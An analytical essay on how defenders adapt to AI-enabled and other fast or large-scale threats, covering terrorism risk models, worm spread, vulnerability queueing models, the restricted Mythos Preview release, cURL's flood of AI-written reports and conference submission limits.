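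The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised both the mathematics and the treatment of terrorist behaviour in the department's assessment. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the review committee, explain in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to an earthquake. The committee wanted a model that predicts what terrorists would do from their goals and the defences they can see. In its words, the probability of their choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

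The difference matters most when a government uses the assessment to choose defences. Suppose it stockpiles a vaccine against the top-ranked pathogen. In a model with fixed probabilities, terrorists keep choosing that pathogen as often as before, so the vaccine seems to prevent more harm than it would against terrorists who can switch to another.

Parnell and colleagues also argue that this method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look negligible, because it multiplies one small probability by another. This argument is less convincing, because each of a thousand possible plots can be very unlikely while the total risk is large.

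In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the experts had already considered terrorists' objectives when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed that terrorists always know which choices will do the most damage, when even the US government, with years of sophisticated modelling, can't always predict that. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody had.

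DHS was right about the second point, but its first answer covers only the defences the experts had in mind. Once those defences change, somebody has to ask the experts again or model the terrorists' reaction. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example of how much can depend on what the attacker learns. An attacker has two plans, A with a 30 percent chance of success and B with a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

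If the attacker knows only these odds, they choose B, and the defender should put everything into stopping B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will use B 60 percent of the time and A otherwise. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while spreading the effort saves 576,000. Brown and Cox conclude that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should choose the defence whose worst case is least bad.

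DHS's objection to assuming that terrorists are all-knowing applies equally to defenders. An assessor who assumes that every firm adopts the best countermeasure as soon as it pays for itself will expect far too much adaptation. The owners of old cars, almost none of whom bought immobilisers, are a better guide to how defenders behave. A model should include the countermeasures that defenders are likely to notice, can afford and have a reason to adopt.

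### Adding a response to an AI risk model

Such a response fits easily into SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues arrange their four factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join quantities and each quantity's likely values depend on the quantities that point to it. Arrows run from AI's benchmark scores to the factors, and from the factors to the yearly loss. An assessor could add coverage, the share of targets that have a particular defence, and draw an arrow from it to the attack step that the defence blocks.

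In the earlier example of a three-step attack, AI raises each step's success rate to 70 percent, so the whole attack succeeds 34 percent of the time. A defence that cuts the first step's success rate to 10 percent lowers this to about 5 percent for the targets that have it. If half of all targets have the defence, the average success rate is about 20 percent.

To make coverage endogenous, the assessor needs an arrow from losses back to coverage. That would create a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. The usual solution is to make a copy of the network for each year and let one year's losses affect the next year's coverage. Suppose that losses would be $3 billion a year without the defence, and that every $1 billion lost persuades another 10 percent of targets to adopt it by the following year:

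| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets with the defence | 0% | 30% | 52% | 69% | 81% |
| Loss | $3.0bn | $2.2bn | $1.7bn | $1.2bn | $0.9bn |

The five-year loss is $9 billion, excluding the cost of the defence, compared with $15 billion if nobody adopts it. The experts who already estimate the four factors could also estimate coverage, for example by predicting how many hospitals will have the defence two years after the first serious attack. The simulation could draw the lag from their range of answers, as it already does for the other factors.

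The model also needs an arrow for how attackers respond. The table assumes that they can't tell which targets have the defence. If they can, they will concentrate on those without it, as Dutch thieves partly did with older cars, and losses will fall more slowly than coverage rises. Attackers may also give up or make more attempts, so success rates should affect the next year's number of actors and attempts. Each new arrow adds a guess, so it is sensible to begin with the one or two defences that would change the result most and leave out the rest until somebody has data on them.

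### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing an assessment can itself set off a response. Suppose that a disaster has a 40 percent chance of happening if experts announce no risk at all, and that every ten percentage points of announced risk frighten people into precautions that lower the true risk by three. If the experts announce a risk of *p*, then

*true risk = 0.4 − 0.3p.*

Announcing 40 percent lowers the true risk to 28 percent, so the forecast is too high. Announcing 28 percent gives a true risk of about 32, so that forecast is too low. The forecast that comes true is the one for which both sides are equal:

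*p = 0.4 − 0.3p, so p = 0.4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.31.*

The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* treats such cases as a paradox in which an accurate forecast may be impossible. A reader replied that one usually exists. As long as the true risk changes smoothly with the announced risk, at least one forecast will still be accurate after people react to it. There may be none if people react suddenly. For example, if a government does nothing until the announced risk reaches 30 percent, then cuts the true risk from 40 percent to 10 percent, any forecast below 30 percent is too low and any forecast of 30 percent or more is too high.

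An exaggerated forecast can lead to less harm than an accurate one. In the smooth example, announcing a risk of 100 percent would lower the true risk to 10 percent. Experts who care about the outcome may therefore be tempted to exaggerate, and the post suggests that this is partly why climate scientists tend to sound gloomier in the media than in their papers. But people stop listening to experts who are regularly wrong. If every ten points of announced risk then lowered the true risk by only one point, the accurate forecast would rise to 36 percent, and later warnings would do less good.

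Reassurance has the opposite problem. An assessor who trusts defenders to cope and announces a risk of 10 percent would leave the true risk at 37 percent. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) added this kind of feedback to an infection model and found that the peak was much lower when people responded faster to the outbreak or to forecasts of it. However, this result comes from a simulation, and there is little evidence on how strongly firms and governments react to published estimates of AI risk.

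Reassuring forecasts may do less damage if they state which actions they depend on. In the blog post's example, the footballer Mohamed Salah didn't stop trying to score when forecasters expected Liverpool to win, because he knew their forecast depended on his goals. Hospital managers who read only that "losses will stay low" have no such reason to act. If they read that losses will stay low provided that hospitals install a certain update within a month, they know which action the forecast depends on.

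Attackers may read the forecast too. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The third-ranked attack then becomes the most likely. Defenders may need to know exactly which hospitals will be late with an update, but there is good reason to tell them privately.

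### Reporting harm with and without a response

An assessor can avoid much of this trouble by publishing at least two estimates, one for if nobody responds and one for if named defenders do. The blog post recommends conditional forecasts like these because they let an expert both warn and predict accurately. In the example of 900 units a year, the assessor might write: "9,000 units if defences stay as they are; about 5,560 if banks start using the new check within two years, including 800 for the cost of running it."

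The gap of about 3,440 units shows what the response is worth, and gives the banks a reason to start. Readers who want a single prediction can combine the two figures. If they think there is a 70 percent chance that the banks will act in time and a 30 percent chance that they never will, the expected harm is

*0.7 × 5,564 + 0.3 × 9,000 ≈ 6,595 units.*

A reader who is less confident in banks can use a different probability without redoing the analysis, which isn't possible when the assessor publishes only the combined figure. Both estimates should also account for how attackers are likely to react, since a check that fraudsters can get around within a year will not halve fraud for eight years.

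The assessor should also define "nobody responds." In the Ebola epidemic, the estimated benefit of treatment beds depended heavily on whether the baseline included people's own precautions. For fraud, the assessor should say whether the higher figure assumes that customers become warier on their own or that their behavior stays fixed too.

Naming a date makes the lower estimate easy to test. If the banks haven't started using the new check by the end of the second year, that estimate is out of date. A further two-year delay would raise it from 5,564 units to about 6,820.

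## When is an attack too fast for people to adapt?

To judge whether an attack is too fast for people to adapt, an assessor needs to know both how long they take to respond and how fast the harm grows. A bank that takes two years to stop a new kind of fraud may still avoid most of the losses if the fraud grows slowly. But when a computer worm infects nearly all its targets in ten minutes, a response within the hour prevents almost no infections.

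The response time is the time people take to notice the attack, decide what to do, and deploy a countermeasure. Noticing alone can take weeks. In the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, the median time before anyone noticed the intruder was 14 days (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026).

If the harm doubles every *d* hours and the response takes *R* hours, then before the response takes effect

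*the harm grows by a factor of 2^(R/d),*

unless the attacker runs out of targets first.

| Harm doubles every | Growth before a response after 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | No targets left | No targets left | No targets left |
| 37 minutes | 3.1 times | No targets left | No targets left |
| 1 day | 1.03 times | 2 times | 128 times |
| 30 days | 1.00 times | 1.02 times | 1.18 times |

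Because the response time is in the exponent, shortening it helps far more when harm is growing quickly. Harm that doubles ten times during the response grows 1,024-fold. If defenders respond in half the time, it doubles five times and grows 32-fold. Spam was a slow threat by this measure. It rose 36-fold in about nine years, doubling every 21 months, so it would have grown roughly fivefold while defenders spent four years building a defence.

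### The Slammer worm

The first two rows of the table use the doubling times of two real worms, Slammer and Code Red. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* gives its initial doubling time as 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer soon slowed down because it clogged the networks it was using. Even so, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre, although it contained no code meant to do damage.

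People reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet for a week while it installed the missing patch.

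Microsoft had released that patch about six months before Slammer, so owners of the software had time to prepare, even though they had only ten minutes to react. An assessor who considers only those ten minutes will wrongly conclude that nobody could have adapted.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. They tested a blocklist of infected addresses and a filter that blocked any message containing the worm. To limit the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, defenders had to react within 20 minutes with the blocklist or within two hours with the filter. Content filtering allows more time because one description of the worm stops every copy, while a blocklist needs a new entry for each infected machine. Against a worm that searched for victims 100 times as fast,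 defenders had about two minutes, even with content filtering.

These times assume that every machine takes part and receives the alert at once. Moore and colleagues also simulated filters at only the 100 largest networks, which together carried about 99 percent of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18 percent of its targets, however quickly the networks reacted. Majority coverage, a useful milestone for car immobilisers, is therefore far too little to contain a fast worm. During the Code Red outbreak, administrators couldn't routinely intervene within a day, let alone within minutes.

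### Deciding in advance

According to the Princeton post, only a widespread automatic shutdown could stop a worm like Slammer. American stock exchanges had already introduced something similar after the crash of October 1987. Their circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges and regulators can spend years choosing these thresholds, because nobody has to decide anything during the fall. In March 2020, the 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days.

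A much shorter pause helped on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and traders had no time to work out why. A futures exchange automatically paused trading in the main S&P 500 contract for five seconds. According to the regulators' report, selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. Individual shares had no such protection, and some briefly traded for a cent. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for them.

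An automatic response can also backfire. China introduced stock market circuit breakers in January 2016, and they ended trading for the day twice in their first four days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, which triggered the halts sooner. The authorities then suspended the system.

Markets suit this kind of defence because a computer can measure a price exactly and a mistaken 15-minute halt does little damage. Blocking network traffic is riskier. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had spread through ordinary web traffic, filtering that traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Attackers can also try to fool the trigger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that attackers can deceive defences based on machine learning, and that making these defences harder to deceive often makes them less accurate.

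Despite these problems, some intrusions now require an automated response. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another locking the files or stealing the data. In 2022 the first group typically took more than eight hours to hand over access, according to Kutscher. In 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first group was increasingly installing the second group's tools during the break-in. That is too little time for a security team to investigate a minor alarm, so the team needs a system that isolates the machine without waiting for permission.

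### When AI speeds up both sides

AI can change the balance between attackers and defenders even if it speeds both up by the same factor, and two 2026 models of software weaknesses show when this happens. Both use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Weaknesses join the line when programmers create them or somebody discovers them, and leave when a defender patches them.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models weaknesses as waiting in a line until defenders patch them or attackers first exploit them. Defenders have a fixed capacity for patching, while the rate of exploitation rises with the number of weaknesses waiting. When AI speeds up arrivals, patching and exploitation fourfold, the line stays the same length, but successful exploits also rise fourfold. For example, if 100 weaknesses arrive a month and attackers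 exploit 40 of them, then at four times the speed 400 arrive and attackers exploit 160, even though each weakness is no more likely to be exploited than before. If patching doesn't speed up, exploits rise more than sixfold.

According to the paper's introduction, exploits can grow faster than proportionally even when both sides gain equally, but this calculation shows only proportional growth. That growth also depends entirely on AI making weaknesses arrive faster. In the paper's example, defenders can initially patch half of the weaknesses that arrive. If AI quadrupled both patching capacity and the speed of exploitation, but weaknesses kept arriving at the same rate, defenders could patch twice as many as arrive, and exploits would fall by about 95 percent under the model's equations.

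Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, take a different approach. They let attackers exploit a weakness repeatedly until somebody patches it, and let each active attacker attract more. Defenders have to find the weakness and then work through their queue of patches. The paper's example doubles the rates at which attackers join and at which defenders find and patch. The last column below doubles the remaining rates too:

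| | Without AI | Attack and defence doubled | Every rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers (joining minus leaving) | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Rate at which defenders find a weakness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity (patching minus arrivals) | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.20 | 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.40 |
| Average exploits per weakness | 34 | No upper limit | 34 |

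The average stays finite only if defenders' finding rate and their spare patching capacity both exceed the attackers' growth rate. In the middle column, attackers join twice as fast but leave no faster, so their growth rate nearly quadruples. Spare patching capacity rises sixfold, but the finding rate only doubles. It falls below the attackers' growth rate, so the average is no longer finite.

The average number of attacks can be infinite even when defenders close most weaknesses early. A few weaknesses stay open for a very long time, and the number of attackers grows so fast in the meantime that these few dominate the average. The growth is the same 2^(R/d) as before, but the response time now varies. Real attackers run out of targets or lose interest. In a second version of the model, where interest fades, the average is always finite.

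Doubling every rate returns the average to 34, but twice as many weaknesses arrive, so total exploits double, as they would in Yun and colleagues' model. Equal acceleration is therefore harmful when AI increases the supply of weaknesses or speeds up attackers' growth more than the slowest step of the defence. According to the second paper, a defender with a fixed budget does best by keeping the finding rate equal to the spare patching capacity, since buying more of whichever is faster achieves little.

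### Exploitation and patching in practice

Measurements from 2025 show that attackers are getting faster, but how much faster is disputed. Google's researchers track the time from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attackers began exploiting flaws before a patch was available. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can lower this average considerably.

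The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, shows an even steeper fall. According to Resilient Cyber, the Clock's median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024. This almost certainly exaggerates the change, partly because the Clock counts published demonstration code as well as real attacks. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects to its unclear definitions and points out that hardly anyone was keeping records of exploited flaws in 2018. The times for recent years also look too short, because nobody has yet had two years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2026.

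Attackers ignore most flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts 146 severe new flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, but it also reports that attackers exploited only 0.8 percent of disclosed flaws. Defenders who could predict which flaws attackers would exploit could skip most of the work of fixing flaws.

Meanwhile, patching has become slower. Verizon's latest annual breach report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the report found that the typical organisation faced about 50 percent more critical flaws than a year earlier, and that the time to fully repair one rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of critical flaws (Insurance Journal, *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities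 Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough*, 2026). The 43-day figure presumably covers only completed repairs, so the true delay is longer.

AI wasn't the main cause in 2025. Verizon's researchers blamed the growing volume of patches more, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. These figures are best treated as a baseline because they predate the strongest hacking models. In 2026, attackers used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. They broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries, according to a news report that Cosandal and colleagues cite.

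Some repairs also take much longer than the average suggests. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found many more very long delays than a simple exponential curve predicts. In a simulation based on these flaws, a learning algorithm that adjusted the amount of patching over time cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90 percent on the same overall budget. The simulation treats all flaws as equally important and ignores practical limits on when systems can be patched, such as a hospital being unable to restart a machine during surgery, but it suggests that better scheduling could reduce some of the delay without more staff.

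### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Defenders have more time to adapt if they know what is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that an AI capability may be very expensive to reach at first but soon becomes much cheaper to copy. Keeping it from criminals forever would take controls that grew more invasive and less effective. She proposes using the time before it spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to strengthen defences. Many of the measures she has in mind, such as training power company staff and planning how to recover from a large attack, involve no AI.

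She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The lag between the leading models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough estimate of how long people have to adapt before criminals get a new capability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) puts their historical lag at around six months to a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said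 it could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. By this estimate, criminals would have something comparable between October 2026 and April 2027.

The buffer may be shorter than that for some tasks. Rescorla cites measurements from this summer in which two Chinese models were competitive with the leading models on some tasks. The lag in hacking may also differ from the lag on general benchmarks, and the buffer ends early if someone steals a model or its developer releases it widely. Someone who has a model's files still needs the computers and skill to run hundreds of copies, though.

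Six months is more than four times the 43 days that a finished repair typically takes. That is enough time to fix one flaw almost everywhere if people try, but far too little for the same staff to fix thousands of flaws, or for owners to replace equipment they keep for 20 years.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a group of large firms and foundations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, as Toner recommends.

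The clearest success was at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers found 271 vulnerabilities with an early version of the model and fixed them in a single release. Browsers are unusually easy to patch because one organisation controls the code and most copies update themselves.

When Anthropic announced the model, it said that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found. That figure dates from the start of the effort, so it doesn't show how quickly maintainers worked afterwards. Someone has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. In many open-source projects, volunteers do this work. According to the Center for Internet Security, some programmes for reporting flaws, including that of the widely used tool cURL, have closed because they received more reports than they could handle.

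For organisations without access to Mythos Preview, each published patch also brought a risk, because it alerted attackers to a flaw. Healey reports Anthropic's finding that the model, given known vulnerabilities, could produce eight distinct working exploits within hours for well under $20,000. Early access therefore gives software makers a head start on finding flaws, but from the day they publish a patch, organisations have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. By July, Healey was writing that models of this class had made such capabilities available to everyone.

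### Who gains more from the same tools?

Mozilla's Bobby Holley is optimistic because the number of defects in a program is finite. If AI can find nearly all of them, defenders can eventually fix them and leave attackers with few to exploit. Defenders also have the source code and the right to change it. They can use AI to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error, which removes weaknesses so that defenders don't have to detect attacks on them in time. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which was rewritten in such a language in less than two weeks with the help of one of Anthropic's models. He cautions that engineers can hardly review so much new code, so nobody yet knows how much safer it is.

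Rescorla expects attackers to lead for some time, because they have tools similar to the defenders', will tend to find the same flaws, and can exploit those flaws before defenders deploy the patches. He doesn't accept Firefox as a counterexample, because Mozilla had the model before attackers did.

Healey also expects an early period that favours attackers, and compares it to the years of Slammer and Code Red. He cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. Under pressure from customers and governments, Microsoft took 8,500 employees off new Windows features for two months and retrained them to write secure software. Large outbreaks later became less common, but defenders had adapted only after years of losses. Healey expects AI defences to benefit mainly the best-funded organisations and the customers of large platforms, while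 industrial controls, hospital devices and home routers remain exposed.

Holley's argument and the queueing models lead to opposite forecasts because they make different assumptions about how quickly new flaws will be found. If AI mostly uncovers old flaws, discoveries will surge and then decline, and engineers will eventually patch flaws faster than they are found. If AI-written software adds new flaws as fast as engineers remove old ones, the backlog will never clear. Repeated scans of the same program would help to settle this. If a stronger model searched Firefox next year and found only 20 serious flaws, that would support Holley's argument, whereas another 300 would suggest that many more remain.

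Whichever forecast is right, defenders probably gain more where a single company can find a flaw, fix it and update every copy automatically, as with browsers and phones. Attackers probably keep their lead for years against equipment that its makers no longer support. A hospital can't patch an unsupported scanner, but it can disconnect the scanner from the internet before an attack begins.

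## When do scale and irreversible harm defeat adaptation?

Some attacks succeed even though people have time to react. The usual explanation is scale, which covers two different problems. One is a large number of low-effort attempts, which exhausts the people who have to deal with them. The other is a single event that harms a great many people at once, such as a pandemic. Defenders can learn from low-effort attempts, because each one does limited damage and another soon follows, but they may have no smaller events to learn from before a catastrophe.

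### The price of one more attempt

Email providers can block billions of spam messages a day because filtering each additional message costs almost nothing. Defense is harder when a person has to review each attempt. Suppose AI can write a plausible report of a software flaw for $1, and an engineer paid $50 an hour needs two hours to check it. A thousand reports would cost $1,000 to write and $100,000 to check. An engineer with 1,500 hours a year for this work could check only 750 of them, and the rest would go unread, including any that described serious flaws.

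Computing costs no longer hold many senders back. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much computing power small AI models would need to repeat past disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning frauds and similar schemes. Ten older data-centre chips, which together sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for any of them. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small would do the job well.

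The developers of cURL, a tool for moving data over the internet, have faced two floods of AI-written reports. cURL has an estimated 30 billion installations, in devices from phones to cars, and the project used to pay people who found security flaws in it. During 2025, more and more of the reports described flaws that a language model had made up. LWN recounts how Daniel Stenberg, the project's founder, tried to stop them. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards.

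The invented reports soon almost disappeared, and accurate ones replaced them. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) says that reports were arriving in April at about double the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16 percent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Nobody can tell how much ending the rewards contributed, because the models improved so much at the same time.

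Accurate reports are harder to cope with than junk, because a spam filter can discard junk, while most of these reports point to something that needs fixing. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May more than one arrived each day. For each one, somebody has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and explain it to the public. Stenberg was already working more than 50 hours a week, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he worked.

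In July the maintainers stopped accepting reports for a month. They came back rested, and Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, since they could keep searching the code with the same tools. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first high-severity one since 2023, which led the developers to release early. If they had stopped reading reports altogether, they might have missed it.

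Since 26 October, cURL's maintainers have asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess and repair them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, and that each report takes as much work as before. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which cURL had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about.

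cURL is probably safer for all this, because its developers had confirmed and dealt with dozens of vulnerabilities by November. What the flood threatens is the handful of people who do the work. An assessor who counted only the repaired flaws would miss that the defence depends on their not giving up.

### Conferences with more papers than readers

Scientific conferences have the same problem with manuscripts. The public list for the 2027 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, shows 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have to read almost 17 papers on average, even if only one member read each paper.

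Reviewers used to treat careful writing as a sign of months of work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that they no longer can, because one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a subcommittee can read in a review cycle. Some of these manuscripts are correct. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding them, and then can't answer questions about their own results.

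For 2027 the committee therefore limited each author to five submissions, made authors' names and papers public, and required a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use language models. The committee calls these rules experiments.

It is too early to say whether they work. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without limits, so the 1,665 it received could be a failure or a partial success. Submissions to two related conferences with earlier deadlines grew by only 50 and 66 percent, but authors had stronger AI models by STOC's deadline.

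Limiting submissions per author does little when the growth comes from many authors who each submit a few papers. The machine-learning conference ICLR now allows 20 papers per author, which fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded the year before. It also allows only one paper from authors with no qualified reviewer on their team. Papers from teams without a reviewer made up about 20 percent of submissions in 2026, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had submitted more than one. Rejecting all the papers from those people would have cut total submissions by only 8 percent. STOC's committee puts ICLR's submissions for 2027 at 60,000, three times as many as in 2026.

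The video may do more, because it makes each attempt more expensive. A conference can require it without waiting for others to do the same, unlike the puzzles once proposed for email senders. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), thinks that faking a video of an author would be prohibitively expensive for now. That may change, since AI video keeps getting cheaper.

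Declarations of AI use are easy to fake, and they have failed at conferences much as they did at cURL. NeurIPS (2026) found so many apparent breaches among its position papers that its organisers could no longer rely on authors' declarations.

All these rules also keep out people who have done nothing wrong. Fortnow worries about students whose adviser has already reached the limit of five, and about authors who are not native speakers of English and have to present on video. ICLR's organisers acknowledge that their limits constrain established researchers from other fields and junior ones with a backlog of good papers. They also worry that qualified reviewers will agree to be listed as authors on papers they didn't work on. SocArXiv, an online archive for social science, had the bluntest rule. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months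 to relieve its moderators. The rule applied to careful and careless papers alike. At STOC, authors can at least ask the committee chair for an exception.

Institutions can also make volume less rewarding. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theorists that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward. A fourth paper would then do little for the candidate's chances, though a student who doesn't know which departments have adopted the rule would still have a reason to write one.

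AI can also do some of the reading. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects it to make reviewing faster and better. Many mathematicians already run their drafts through a model before posting them, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Errors that undermined a central claim appeared in 5.95 percent of 656 papers from before August 2026 and 1.46 percent of 137 papers from August and September. The later figure represents only two papers, but the share with no detected error also rose, from 36 to 61 percent. When mathematicians check their own drafts first, they take on part of the defensive work that would otherwise fall to reviewers.

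This mainly helps with correctness. Reviewers also have to decide which results are worth the field's attention, and ICLR's organisers don't want to leave that decision to AI. So even if machines check every proof, the number of papers a conference can judge properly will depend on how many experts it has.

### A rare success among many attempts

A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts works very well against spam but may not be enough when a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. With ten attempts a year, the yearly chance is 0.1 percent. If AI makes the attack cheap enough for 1,000 attempts a year, the chance rises to about 10 percent, even though each attempt is no more dangerous than before. Blocking nine in ten of those attempts cuts the chance to about 1 percent, which may still be far too high.

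People can start responding to frequent harm after the first losses, but with large, irreversible harm, the first loss is already the disaster. A model in which accumulated harm triggers the response will therefore show no response until it is too late. OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion is meant to identify such threats.

What matters then is whether defenders finish their protection before the disaster comes. If the yearly rate is 10 percent and protection takes *L* years, then

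*chance that the catastrophe comes first = 1 − e^(−0.1L)*

This assumes that the risk stays constant until the protection is complete and then drops to zero.

| Yearly risk | Protection takes 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

A ten-year programme of countermeasures would be tolerable if the risk of irreversible harm were 1 percent a year, but at 10 percent a year the harm would more likely than not occur before the programme was finished.

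Most protections arrive gradually. If a 10 percent annual risk of catastrophe falls steadily to zero over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 39 percent, compared with 63 percent if the risk stays at 10 percent throughout. This is a good reason to start with measures that people can put in place quickly, even if they are far from complete.

The formula counts time from when defenders begin work, but without a catastrophe they may need another prompt, such as a near miss in which an attack fails by luck. Suppose that near misses occur at a rate of 0.3 a year and catastrophes at 0.1, and that protection takes two years once work starts. There is a 75 percent chance that a near miss comes before the first catastrophe, and an 82 percent chance that no catastrophe occurs in the two years after it. Multiplying the two gives a 61 percent chance of being protected in time. The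 chance that a catastrophe comes first is therefore 39 percent, compared with 18 percent if defenders had started at once.

If people ignore half of the near misses, the risk rises to 51 percent. They may ignore a near miss because an attack that failed by luck looks much like one that the existing defences stopped, and the people who run those defences have a reason to prefer the second explanation. Companies and governments may also keep near misses secret, which prevents others from learning from them.

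### Behaviour and vaccines in 2020

Pandemics are a useful test because they harm huge numbers of people, but over months. People have time to adapt as a pandemic spreads, but its first victims are harmed before that happens.

In the COVID-19 pandemic, behaviour changed within weeks. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to track visits to more than two million American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which they attributed only 7 to legal restrictions. They estimated the effect of the restrictions by comparing similar businesses in the same local area on either side of a boundary, where only one government had ordered people to stay at home. Visits had begun to fall before the orders, and they fell further in counties with more reported deaths.

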